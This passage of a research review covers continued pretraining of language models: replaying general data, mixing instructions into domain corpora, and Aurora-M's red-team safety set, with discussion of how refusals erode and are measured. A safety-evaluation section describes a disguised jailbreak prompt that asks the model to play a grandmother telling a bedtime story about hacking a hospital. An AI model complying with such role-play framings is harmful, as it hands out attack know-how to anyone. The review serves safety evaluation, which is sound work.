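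Marek and colleagues then trained the Llama chat model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting as the drop in its average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, one of them MMLU. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they applied it to generated text or to pretraining data from OLMo 3, an unrelated open model. Training on the OLMo data with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text on top of Verilog.

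This result is a warning for anyone who plans to replay a public web corpus into a chat model, because the corpus may differ from the general text the model learned from. However, the result comes from only one small model, and its new data were descriptions paired with code, so a long run on raw documents might behave differently.

Replay also can't help much when a model has no room left for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing its English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could not, even with the KL penalty. Some developers now train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the trade-off for those models may be worse than the mild one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

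### When replay helps the domain

In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, new text was plentiful and compute was limited, so each replayed token displaced useful new text. But in many fields, text is so scarce that the developer has already used every document several times, and replay displaces only another repetition of those documents.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested this with models of 150 million parameters. Each model trained on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following). The rest was general web text. They compared ending training on target data alone with mixing general text into this last stage. To keep total compute the same, they shortened the earlier general stage.

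The mixed runs reached a lower loss on the target domain itself. Kotha and Liang express the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data the plain method would need to match the result. The gain ranged from 1.09 times for code to 1.87 times in the best case, where replay had the same effect as increasing the target data from 4 million to about 7.5 million tokens.

Replay may help for two reasons. Training can be unstable in the first steps on a new kind of data, and general text slightly reduces this instability. A model trained repeatedly on a small dataset also tends to memorise it, and mixing in other text may limit this. If the second explanation is right, replay should help less when much of the target data was already used in earlier training. Consistent with this, replay in the last stage no longer helped, and sometimes hurt, when three quarters of the target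 data had appeared in the earlier stage.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, when they mixed pretraining data into fine-tuning data. As they increased the share of pretraining data, the loss on held-out fine-tuning data first fell and then rose, and the effect was stronger in small models. Datasets unlike the pretraining data, such as a collection of mathematics problems, caused more forgetting and benefited most from the added pretraining data.

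Replay can also benefit larger models. Kotha and Liang trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Replaying SlimPajama, a stand-in for Llama's unpublished pretraining data, improved accuracy on a Basque test of common-sense reasoning by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang used stand-in data with the ordinary next-token loss, the combination that increased forgetting in Marek and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because Kotha and Liang measured what a base model learned, while Marek and colleagues measured what a chat model kept.

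The Basque run kept all of its target text and trained for longer to include replay, so its results do not contradict the curve from Ibrahim and colleagues. Replay hurts domain performance when it displaces fresh domain text. When domain text is scarce and the developer can pay for a longer run, a moderate amount of replay may also improve domain performance.

Replay still doesn't make up for introducing the domain late. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. For some models, they used only general text. For others, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens came from a domain dataset of about 300 million tokens, repeated as needed, up to about 33 times. They then trained all the models on the domain dataset. The domains were chemistry, mathematical proofs and music notation.

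The models trained on the domain early reached a lower final loss, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For music, they matched the general model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. They also forgot less general text in the last stage, probably because they had less left to learn.

Baek and colleagues then added 10% and 20% replay to the last stage for music. The 10% ratio helped the model that had seen only general text, and higher replay slowed its overfitting. But with 10% replay, that model still did much worse than the model with early exposure and no replay. The model with early exposure also did better at every replay ratio they tested.

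Most developers can't act on this finding, because they start from a model that someone else has already pretrained. Early exposure can also be worse than late exposure when the dataset is very small. With 30 million tokens of music, waiting until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining and making music 1% of them worked better. That amounts to continued pretraining with 99% replay and the music dataset repeated about seven times. With only 3 million tokens, even this schedule led to overfitting, because the dataset had to be repeated about 67 times to make up the same 1%.

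### What loss leaves out

None of these experiments measured refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues, Abbes and colleagues, and Baek and colleagues all used base models, which have no safety training to lose. In one experiment, Kotha and Liang trained a chat model and found that replaying general instruction data improved its web navigation, but they scored it only on that task. Marek and colleagues also trained a chat model, but they tested its knowledge.

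The average loss on general text would hardly change if refusals disappeared. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text starts a refusal, and the loss on those tokens rises by 5, which cuts their probability to less than 1% of what it was. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005, too little to show in figures rounded to 0.01. If alignment depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response, as Qi and colleagues argue, a model could lose most of its refusals with almost no change in its general loss.

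A KL penalty on generated documents has a similar limitation. It keeps the model's predictions steady on clinical reports and Python programs, but it does not directly constrain how the model responds to harmful requests. To constrain those responses, the developer would have to include harmful requests in the replayed text, and could pair them with the model's own refusals.

General replay might weaken a chat model's alignment. If aligned models tend to slide back towards their pretrained behaviour, as the elastic account suggests, then replaying web pages gives the model more of the kind of text that produced that behaviour. This is speculation, because none of these studies compared a chat model's refusals with and without general replay. Until one does, developers have no good reason to expect that general text at 5% or 25% of the training mix will preserve refusals.

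## Instruction data mixed into medical, legal and financial text

General text gives a model little practice in answering questions, so several developers have mixed instructions and responses into the domain corpus. The main medical and legal recipes start from base models, so their results can show whether instructions help a model use the domain text, but not whether they preserve a chat model's existing behaviour. The finance recipe starts from a chat model, so its results are the most relevant to replay.

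### Turning documents into exercises

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) trained separate copies of LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, for medicine, finance and law. The medical text came from abstracts in the research database PubMed, the financial text from a year of stock news, and the legal text from American court opinions.

They first trained on the raw text alone and tested each model in three ways. In the prompting tests, the model answered questions without training on the task, though some prompts included a few solved examples. In the fine-tuning tests, it first trained on examples of each task. The knowledge tests used no questions and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the right continuation of a medical or legal text than to the wrong ones. The table gives average scores before and after training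 on raw text.

| Field | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 → 41.7 | 64.2 → 66.5 | 36.5 → 36.9 |
| Finance | 58.6 → 57.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | not run |
| Law | 34.2 → 35.0 | 42.0 → 45.4 | 45.0 → 45.6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on raw text gives a model domain knowledge but "drastically hurts" its ability to answer prompts. The averages support a weaker claim. Prompting scores fell by 2.5 points in biomedicine and 1 point in finance, and rose in law. The knowledge gains were also tiny. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. For example, after training on raw medical text, the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a general test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, dropped from 55.7% to 42.6%. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA also lost more on the medical prompts than the smaller one, falling from 48.6 to 44.7.

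They suspect that text from a single field has too little variety in how questions or requests are answered, so they follow each document with exercises about its content, as a school textbook does. A program builds the exercises by searching the text for certain words and sentence patterns. The method therefore needs no human annotators and is practical for a large corpus.

One of their examples is an abstract about pancreastatin, a peptide that affects metabolism in the fat cells of rats. The conversion works roughly like this:

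1. The program keeps at most the first 1,800 tokens of a document, which leaves room for exercises within the model's limit of 2,048 tokens.
2. It takes the paper's title, which says that pancreastatin activates protein synthesis signalling in rat fat cells, and makes it the answer to a request for a summary.
3. It looks for sentences joined by words such as "However" or "Thus". The abstract first says that pancreastatin broadly counteracts insulin. The next sentence begins with "However" and says that the peptide stimulates protein synthesis, including the synthesis that insulin drives. The program removes "However" and asks how the two sentences are related, with "Contradiction" as the answer. It also uses the pair in a second exercise, which gives the first sentence and asks for a contrasting one.
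4. It treats "Thus" as a sign of cause and effect. One sentence in the abstract describes which parts of the cell's machinery the researchers studied, and the sentence before it gives their aim. The exercise asks for the reason behind the first and gives the second as the answer.
5. It picks a sentence with several long specialist words, lists three of them ("mechanisms", "regulation" and "translational") and asks for a description that uses them. The original sentence is the answer.
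6. It places the exercises after the abstract, with a line telling the model to answer from the article.

This abstract produced eight exercises, compared with about two for the average document. Some of the answers are wrong. One treats the two statements about insulin as contradictory, although both are true in the abstract. In another exercise, the question is why pancreastatin has a certain effect, and the answer is that the researchers checked it with a laboratory test. Such errors would be serious if the exercises were meant to teach biology, but they probably matter less here because the abstract supplies the facts and the exercises mainly give practice in answering.

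Cheng and colleagues then mixed the converted documents with general instructions from three public collections, LIMA, WizardLM and Orca. They tried 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2 ratios of converted text to general instructions in each field. A 1:1 ratio worked best for biomedicine and law, and a 1:2 ratio worked best for finance.

These shares are far higher than the usual ratios for general replay, but they are reported without a unit. The financial articles average about 1,100 tokens. If the 1:2 ratio counts documents and each instruction example has 300 tokens, instructions would make up only about a third of the tokens. Each model also trained for only 10,000 steps of 32 sequences, or at most 655 million tokens, which is less than 4% of the size of the legal corpus.

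### How much of the gain comes from the domain text

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on each component of the data mix separately, which most developers of domain models do not do. The table gives the average prompting scores.

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA 7B) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
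| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Converted text | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Converted text and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Adding general instructions to raw text raised the biomedical score by 3.1 points and the financial score by 4.1, but slightly lowered the legal score. Adding them to converted text raised all three scores. This combination gave the best result in every field, beating the original model by 3.1 points in biomedicine, 4.8 in finance and 4.3 in law.

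However, much of this improvement did not need any domain text. In both finance and law, general instructions alone raised the score by 3.6 points, more than the mixture of instructions and raw text did. In biomedicine, general instructions alone lowered the score, so the gain there depended on the medical text. Even so, the full recipe lowered the model's score on US medical licensing exam questions from 34.5 to 33.1. A higher average on domain tests can therefore mean that the model has become better at answering questions, without learning much more about the field.

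Cheng and colleagues ran general tests on versions of the models trained on converted text without the general instructions. On most types of task, these versions did at least as well as the original model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 71.8% to between 72.5% and 73.0%, depending on the field, and accuracy on easy science questions rose by about 4 points. But the medical model recovered only part of its loss on BoolQ, reaching 50.7%, and all three models did worse than the original on open questions about facts.

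In another experiment, which is closer to replay, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the medical exercises as conversations and used them to train Llama 2 7B Chat, the model that Li and Lee trained on raw Chinese text. Its average on the five medical tests rose from 46.2 to 50.9, and all five scores improved. This is encouraging for a developer who has only a chat model to start from. But the comparison covers only medical tasks, so it does not show whether the model could still hold a conversation or refuse a harmful request. The researchers scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, so a model could do well on them without writing a usable response.

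### SaulLM-7B and its undivided mixture

In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) put instruction data directly into the continued pretraining of a legal model. They started from Mistral 7B, a base model, and collected 94 billion tokens of English legal text, including court opinions, legislation, company filings and patents. Removing duplicates and badly extracted pages left about 30 billion.

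About 2% of the final mix, or roughly 600 million of 30 billion tokens, was general text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and GitHub. This text stands in for Mistral's original training data, which Mistral has not disclosed. The share of general text varies widely among legal models. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), which builds a Chinese legal model on Baichuan 7B, used a corpus of 80% general text to retain general ability.

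Colombo and colleagues also added two instruction collections, Super-NaturalInstructions and FLAN, which recast existing language datasets as instructions with answers. They took the idea from research suggesting that language models translate well partly because their pretraining text happens to contain translated passages. By analogy, some conversational data in pretraining might prepare a model for conversation. They report the percentage of general text in the mix but not the percentage of instructions.

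The SaulLM-7B paper reports that the instruction data was beneficial but gives no measurement of the benefit. SaulLM-7B did better than the original Mistral 7B on LegalBench-Instruct, the paper's own revision of a legal benchmark. But the two models differ in legal text, general text and instruction data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Isolating the effect of the instruction data would require a second model trained on the same corpus without the two instruction collections.

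The benchmark makes the gain harder to interpret. The original LegalBench prompts contain solved examples and often accept only "Yes" or "No". Colombo and colleagues removed the examples, which they found distracted small models, and ended the prompts with an explicit instruction about the answer's format. SaulLM-7B had already trained on FLAN, which is full of tasks with short, fixed answers, although they describe the model at this stage as not instruction-tuned. Some of its advantage over Mistral 7B may therefore come from following the format instruction rather than from knowing more law.

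After continued pretraining, they tuned the model on 600,000 general instructions and on conversations that Mistral's chat model wrote about legal documents. They left out preference training because it brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Developers often use preference training to teach refusals, so a legal score was a poor basis for deciding whether the model needed it.

The evaluation plan for SaulLM-7B consists of the legal benchmark, three legal subjects from MMLU and a measure of how well the model predicts new legal documents. These tests measure gains in the legal domain, but not general ability or safety. SaulLM-7B is therefore a useful example of how to build such a corpus, but it provides almost no evidence about what the instruction data preserved.

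### Joint training of a finance model

*Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining raw text with instructions, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model. The financial text came from 70 websites and several thousand books. The instruction data included financial tasks, mathematics problems and large public collections of conversations such as UltraChat and ShareGPT.

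MT-Bench measures instruction following with 80 two-turn conversations in which another language model rates the responses from 1 to 10. The original chat model scored 7.89. After continued pretraining on financial text alone, it scored 1. Mixing general text into the financial text left the score at 1, and training on general text alone gave 1.01.

This collapse is much more complete than the earlier ones. When Jindal and colleagues trained the same chat model on a billion tokens of news, it kept more than half of its IFEval score. A uniform rating of 1 suggests that the model had stopped producing usable responses, perhaps because it ignored the conversation format. Ke and colleagues examined the outputs and attribute the poor results to the model forgetting how to follow instructions. None of the raw-text versions beat the original model on average, even on financial tests.

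Ke and colleagues built the general text in these runs from existing supervised training datasets, including Natural Instructions, school mathematics problems and dialogues. The model was therefore trained on many questions with answers, but it still lost the ability to converse. The same could happen to a chat model trained with the SaulLM-7B approach, because Colombo and colleagues added a similar collection to their pretraining corpus. Replaying questions and answers may not be enough to prevent this if they lack the conversation format that the chat model learned.

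Instruction tuning without the raw text did far less damage. The model scored 6.21 on MT-Bench when tuned on financial instructions alone, 7.32 with general instructions and 7.20 with a mixture of the two. It improved greatly on the kinds of financial task in its training data, but hardly at all on new kinds. The next table compares the main versions, each using the mixture of general and financial data.

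| Training | Financial tests | General tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | no better than the original | no better than the original | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | large gain on familiar tasks, little on new ones | little change | 7.20 |
| Raw text, then instructions | better than instructions only | better than instructions only | no figure given |
| Both together | best | best | 7.29 |

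The order of the last two rows is the main evidence for joint training, but Ke and colleagues show it only in charts of averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Their explanation is plausible. If raw text comes first, the model loses its ability to follow instructions and must relearn it in the next stage. If raw text and instructions are mixed, the loss on the instructions discourages forgetting throughout, and the model can be trained to use new knowledge as it learns it.

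The 7.29 score comes from the final recipe, which also has a second phase with more books and exercises, so the comparison with 7.20 is not exact. Still, raw text did no visible further harm to conversation when mixed with instructions. The model scored about 0.6 points below the original, roughly the same drop as from instruction tuning alone.

### What the half-and-half mixture contained

The raw corpus was much larger than the instruction data, so Ke and colleagues cut it to the same size. In the first and longer phase of training, the mix was 25% financial text, 25% general text, 10% financial instructions and 40% general instructions. Meta has not published the data it used to tune Llama 3, so the general instructions are a substitute for true replay.

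Ke and colleagues compute the loss on every token of raw text but only on the responses in the instruction data. So if the raw text and instruction data have the same number of tokens, raw text supplies more than half of the tokens that train the model.

They also tried keeping the whole raw corpus, which did better on general tests and worse on financial ones. They suggest that the extra raw text helped preserve general knowledge, and that the smaller corpus gave more weight to the instructions, which the financial tasks depend on. So no single ratio is best for both kinds of test, and the half-and-half split partly reflects a preference for financial tasks.

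The domain gain was large on familiar kinds of task. The average score across five tests, covering sentiment, central bank policy, names and summaries, rose from 52.8 for the original model to 75.8 after joint training. News summarisation improved most, from 11.5 to 54.2, though the original model may simply have written summaries of the wrong length or style.

Knowledge of finance did not improve in the same way. The score on the financial part of MMLU fell from 65.7% to 63.9%. On 90 difficult questions from Chartered Financial Analyst exams, joint training raised accuracy from 34.4% to 35.6%, a gain of one correct answer. A later stage of preference training on exam material raised it to 55.6%, so the strong exam results of the finished model, Llama-Fin, come mostly from that stage.

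Results on new kinds of financial tasks vary too much for an average to be meaningful. On one test of travel insurance claims, accuracy was 6.4% for the original model, 98.5% after joint training and 41.5% after preference training. Ke and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can lower accuracy on tasks that are easy without it.

General knowledge mostly survived. After joint training, the full MMLU score was 47.2%, against 48.1% before, and the score on a test of science questions barely changed. Accuracy on open factual questions fell from 18.5% to 16.2%, while scores on several common-sense tests improved. After preference training, the final model answered 19.2% of the factual questions correctly, slightly more than the original, and scored 7.36 on MT-Bench, down from the original's 7.88. Ke and colleagues call this MT-Bench score competitive with the original's, which seems fair.

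Training with LoRA matched full training when the data contained only instructions, but did clearly worse when the data included raw text. Together with Li and Lee's results, this suggests that adapters are a poor substitute for mixing the data when the aim is to learn from a large corpus.

### LLAWA and the case against continued pretraining

In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) use LLAWA, a model for Taiwanese law, to question these recipes' assumption that the domain text is worth training on. They started from TAIDE, a Taiwanese chat model whose developers had already trained Llama 3 8B on 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then continued its pretraining on 107 billion tokens, of which 56 billion were Taiwanese legal documents and 41 billion were German ones, because German law influenced Taiwan's. The remaining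 10 billion included Buddhist scriptures, since legal Chinese resembles Classical Chinese, and a database of facts about everyday concepts.

The corpus list includes neither ordinary web text nor instructions, so LLAWA's replay ratio was effectively zero. Chen and colleagues restored its ability to answer questions afterwards by training it on general conversations from the TaiwanChat dataset and a set of legal tasks. They trained one version on the conversations first and then the legal tasks, and another on the two shuffled together.

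For comparison, they also tuned two ordinary chat models on the legal tasks with LoRA, without continued pretraining. Llama 3 8B Instruct became Bllawa, and Mistral Nemo Instruct, which has 12 billion parameters, became Blawstral. The table gives accuracy on four-option bar exam questions, on questions from a law journal and on choosing the conclusion of a judges' symposium. The last column gives GPT-4o's grade for 40 exam essays, based on reference answers.

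| Model | Bar exam | Journal | Symposium | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE | 24.9 | 33.5 | 51.4 | 77.6 |
| LLAWA, conversations then legal tasks | 25.4 | 30.2 | 53.5 | not run |
| LLAWA, both together | 28.6 | 33.5 | 53.1 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.8 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Bllawa | 36.6 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 27.2 | 31.0 | 51.3 | 74.3 |
| Blawstral | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 62.0 |

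LLAWA gained little from all this text. The better version answered 28.6% of the bar exam questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 38.8% with no legal training. Blawstral improved by more than 10 points after tuning on a single graphics card.

Chen and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining can help with some legal reasoning but weaken a model's responses to prompts. Their results do not establish that it weakens those responses. TAIDE scored at chance on the bar exam before any legal pretraining, so the legal text did not cause the gap between LLAWA and Llama 3. A fair test would include a version of TAIDE with the same instruction tuning but no legal pretraining, which their comparison lacks. They also did not measure LLAWA between pretraining and instruction tuning, when any damage from the raw text would be easiest to see.

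The results raise doubts about whether a 3.6-point gain justifies eight days on 16 high-end processors, especially since some of that gain may come from the later tuning. But Chen and colleagues did not try continued pretraining with replay, so their results are not evidence against it. They list not knowing the best ratio of general to legal text as a limitation of their work.

Results from the instruction stage weakly support mixing. The version of LLAWA trained on conversations and legal tasks together scored about 3 points higher on both sets of multiple-choice questions than the version trained on them one after the other, but slightly lower on the symposium. The journal set has only 242 questions, so the gap there is eight answers, and the two versions also trained for different numbers of passes over the conversations.

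The harm from leaving out general instructions is clearer in the essay results. When Chen and colleagues tuned Bllawa and Blawstral on legal tasks alone, the models' essay grades fell by 17 and 12 points, respectively. Blawstral improved on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested it only on those would have missed the decline in its writing.

Training on text in the local language also looks more useful when judged by the essays. TAIDE scored 14 points lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct on the bar exam but 9 points higher on the essays. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) compared 13 models on Taiwanese law and found a similar pattern. Models trained on more Traditional Chinese or Taiwanese legal text beat larger general models on open-ended tasks and on predicting judgments. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the text was responsible, but it suggests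 that LLAWA's poor exam results do not generalise to all legal pretraining.

### Conversation can survive without refusals

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) argues that developers should not judge domain training by its target score alone, because a medical answer, for example, also depends on ordinary reading comprehension. The same reasoning applies to refusals, but none of these four projects included harmful requests in its evaluations. Ke and colleagues mention that sensitive fields such as medicine require strict attention to ethics, but leave this to future work. Chen and colleagues applied preference training to LLAWA to favour correct legal answers over the model's own, and this training lowered every score they measured.

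An MT-Bench score can't replace a safety test. The benchmark measures how well a model helps with writing, mathematics and similar tasks in conversation, so a model could score well and still comply with every harmful request it receives.

Instruction replay might even weaken refusals. It consists mostly of harmless requests with helpful responses, the kind of data that eroded safety in the fine-tuning experiments. The examples Bach and colleagues found most damaging had short answers, and many of the exercises by Cheng and colleagues have answers that are only a word or a title. The conversations Ke and colleagues used may contain some refusals, but none of the datasets they list is dedicated to safety.

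It is unknown whether the same damage occurs when instructions are only part of a larger mix. A developer who follows the finance recipe has good reason to expect that the model can still hold a conversation, but would have to measure its refusals separately and probably add refusal examples to the mix.

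## Aurora-M: instruction and safety data inside continued pretraining

A volunteer collaboration added a dedicated safety dataset when it built Aurora-M, an open model with 15 billion parameters for English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. In *AURORA-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) describe how they continued pretraining StarCoderPlus, a code model that could also write English, on 435 billion tokens, 435 times as many as Li and Lee used.

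StarCoderPlus was not a safety-trained chat model, so it had no trained refusals to lose. We can therefore use Aurora-M to judge whether developers can add safety during continued pretraining, but not whether replay preserves safety that a model already has.

### Two stages of training

The first stage used 377 billion tokens, mostly web pages and code. It included the Stack, a collection of source code that the StarCoder models had already trained on, so part of this stage was general replay. The team also mixed in some instruction data, including translation tasks, calls to software tools and chemical formulae recast as instructions. In their release post for *Aurora-M*, Mishra, Nakamura and colleagues call these instructions lower in quality but more generic.

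The second stage used 58 billion tokens, with a larger share of code, extra copies of Wikipedia and less English web text. The team saved its best instruction data for this stage to keep the model from overfitting to it. The additions included UltraChat conversations, the Tulu 2 instruction collection, mathematics problems and the new safety set. The paper's appendix lists 13 instruction collections for the first stage and 23 for the second. Ten appear in both, so the second stage also replayed much of the first stage's instruction data.

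Each weight update processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The first stage took 90,000 updates and the second 14,000. The learning rate peaked early at 10⁻⁴, then declined on a schedule that would have reached 10⁻⁵ at 120,000 updates. If one schedule covered both stages, the rate fell from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ during the second stage, so the model trained on the safety data at less than a quarter of the peak rate.

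### What the model kept and gained

The table compares StarCoderPlus with Aurora-M. Higher scores are better.

| Test | StarCoderPlus | Aurora-M |
|---|---|---|
| English, average of six tests | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| Python problems (HumanEval), first attempt | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Python problems (MBPP), first attempt | 33.6 | 38.6 |
| Code in six other languages | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| Repairing faulty code | 4.7 | 14.2 |
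| Finnish, no worked examples | 34.9 | 51.8 |
| Japanese, average of eight tests | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Vietnamese, average of four tests | 32.4 | 37.4 |
| Hindi, average of four tests | 30.4 | 34.2 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that Aurora-M avoided catastrophic forgetting in English and code. The scores support this, although the English average overstates retention because its whole gain comes from two tests. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 13.6% to 36.5%, and the score on a reading test rose from 34.9 to 49.0. The average on the other four tests fell by about 1 point, with the largest drop, from 58.1 to 54.7, on the common-sense test HellaSwag. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to the second stage's instruction data, which included reworked problems from the same source as the test.

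Results in the new languages also improved unevenly. In Japanese, the score on one set of factual questions rose from 17.7 to 50.8, but the summarisation score fell from 16.9 to 8.8. The Hindi score on TruthfulQA fell from 48.8 to 43.3. This drop is poor evidence that the model became less truthful, because StarCoderPlus scored close to chance on the other three Hindi tests and its Hindi was probably too weak for most of the questions.

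The team did not train a version without the old code and English text, so we can't tell how much replay contributed to retention. The instruction data probably explains some of the gains on question-answering tests, but the team did not train a version without it either, so we can't tell how much.

### How the team built the safety set

The team named its safety set the Biden-Harris Redteam dataset, after the US executive order on AI of October 2023. Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. The set covers concerns the team drew from the order, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, privacy violations, other illegal acts and attempts to get around safety controls. The US government rescinded the order in January 2025, but most of these categories also appear in ordinary refusal training.

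The team built the set roughly as follows:

1. They started with about 170,000 prompts published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, many from conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful output. They kept only the worker's first message and selected about 4,000 that matched their categories.
2. They wrote templates with blanks for an action and a weapon, for example, and filled these from lists to produce more requests.
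3. GPT-4 drafted safe responses. Many were stock refusals, which the team considered unhelpful, so they removed short refusals and near-duplicates.
4. For about 1,000 requests, they wrote responses by hand or had Aurora-M, as it stood after the first stage, expand GPT-4's drafts.
5. Five of the paper's authors volunteered to review the responses, and edited or discarded unsafe ones.

Nakamura and colleagues give the total as about 5,000 pairs, but the five training subsets listed in the dataset's documentation, *Aurora-M Redteam Dataset*, add up to 6,161. Overlap may explain some of the difference, because one subset of 565 pairs is a filtered and expanded version of the largest, which has 3,997. The paper describes the set as human-reviewed, but according to the documentation, the team made only spot checks and minor edits to the 1,080 pairs on chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological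 risks, since most of the responses were simple refusals.

The team had Aurora-M write part of the data so that the responses would resemble its own output, which they hypothesised would reduce over-refusal. For the same reason, they included harmless requests that look harmful, such as summarising a scholarly book about pornography. For technology with both peaceful and military uses, the responses give a warning followed by general information. Other developers might grade some of these responses as harmful, which is another reason not to compare safety scores across studies.

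Many responses explain the refusal, as did later ones by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues. The Aurora-M team wanted the explanations to make the responses more helpful, and did not test whether explaining refusals also made safety last longer.

### The size of the safety set

If we assume 200 tokens per pair, 5,000 pairs contain 1 million tokens. One pass over them would make up about 0.002% of the second stage's 58 billion tokens, and using all 6,161 pairs gives the same rounded figure. Spread evenly over 14,000 updates, the 5,000 pairs would appear about once every three updates, and each update also contains 4.2 million tokens of other material.

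The team may have repeated the set many times, but neither the paper nor the release post gives the number of passes. The set would need 58 passes to make up 0.1% of the stage and 580 to make up 1%. The post mentions oversampling Wikipedia and Python code, but not the safety data.

Qi and colleagues found that small datasets can quickly change a model's safety, but they did not mix their harmful examples with other data. We would not expect one pass at 0.002% to have a comparable effect. If the team used only one pass, much of any large safety gain probably came from elsewhere in the second stage.

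### How the team measured safety

Nakamura and colleagues compared two versions of Aurora-M, which they call the base model and the red-teamed model. They tested both on a published suite of safety tests and on DangerousQA, a set of harmful questions. They also wrote 40 English prompts, some with GPT-4's help, and translated them into six other languages, for a total of 280. Some of these prompts disguise the request, for example by asking the model to play the user's grandmother telling a bedtime story about hacking a hospital.

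Four of the authors graded both models' responses to the 280 prompts. A harmful response scored −2, a harmless but unhelpful one 1, and a response that was both harmless and helpful 2. The final measure, which they call the Continual Alignment Redteam Percentage (CARP), is the total as a share of the highest possible total. For n responses with scores s₁ to sₙ,

CARP = 100 × (s₁ + … + sₙ) / 2n

A model that responds harmfully to every prompt scores −100%, and one that unhelpfully refuses every prompt scores 50%. A model that gives ideal responses to three quarters of the prompts and harmful ones to the rest also scores 50%. A higher score can therefore mean fewer harmful responses, more helpful ones, or both. The second stage also contained a lot of general instruction data, which could have raised the score by making harmless responses more helpful without making harmful ones rarer.

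The other tests do point to a real reduction in harm. Compared with the base model, the red-teamed model had lower harmfulness scores on the published suite, a lower attack success rate on DangerousQA, and higher CARP scores. Nakamura and colleagues identify dual-use weapons technology, cyberattacks and privacy as areas where more training could help.

The team's own test is weaker evidence than the published tests. The graders were all authors, one of them had helped edit the training responses, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which model wrote each response. The team also chose the harm categories for both the training set and the test, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than an outsider's requests would. In the release post, the team says it believes the model does not refuse too much, but it reports no over-refusal score.

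### Safety in other languages

The red-teamed model also scored better in languages other than English, although the safety set was mostly English. Nakamura and colleagues point to German, which was not one of the model's target languages, and call the result a strong indication that safety training carries over between languages.

German is a better test of transfer than some of the other languages. The safety set includes 157 pairs on local laws and customs, some of them in languages other than English. The published examples include Japanese and Spanish, so the model had some direct safety training in Japanese. None of the published examples is in German, and the team made no special effort to cover it. However, the second stage also included conversations from OpenAssistant, a multilingual collection that contains German, so the model may have learned some of its German behaviour directly.

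If English refusals carry over, a developer may need fewer examples in the new language than Li and Lee's results suggest. But Aurora-M's improvement was measured against a model with no safety training. Even a large improvement could leave the model less safe in German than in English, so a developer would still have to test each language separately.

### What caused the safety gain

The paper describes the safety training in two ways. When it explains the two stages, it places the safety set in the second, among 58 billion tokens of other data. In its safety section, it says the team instruction-tuned the model on the safety set and measured safety before and after, as if this were a separate step involving only about 5,000 pairs.

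The release materials support the first account. Mishra and colleagues describe the base model as trained on 377 billion tokens, and the red-teamed model as that base trained on a further 58 billion tokens of instruction data "mixed with" the safety set. They also say they put the training portion of the safety set into the second stage, along with Wikipedia, English text and Python code. According to a note in the team's *Aurora-M* collection of released models, the red-teamed version trained on a number of instruction datasets and the safety set. The update counts also agree, since 90,000 updates of 4.2 million tokens come to 377 billion tokens and 14,000 come to about 59 billion.

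The before-and-after comparison therefore covers the entire second stage, so the safety set is only one possible cause of the gain. Another is the conversations in UltraChat, Tulu 2 and OpenAssistant, which show an assistant behaving politely and probably contain some refusals. The team also anonymised sensitive information, such as government ID numbers, in the second stage's web text, which could have affected the privacy results. Nakamura and colleagues report no ablation that separates these causes by repeating the second stage with only the safety set removed.

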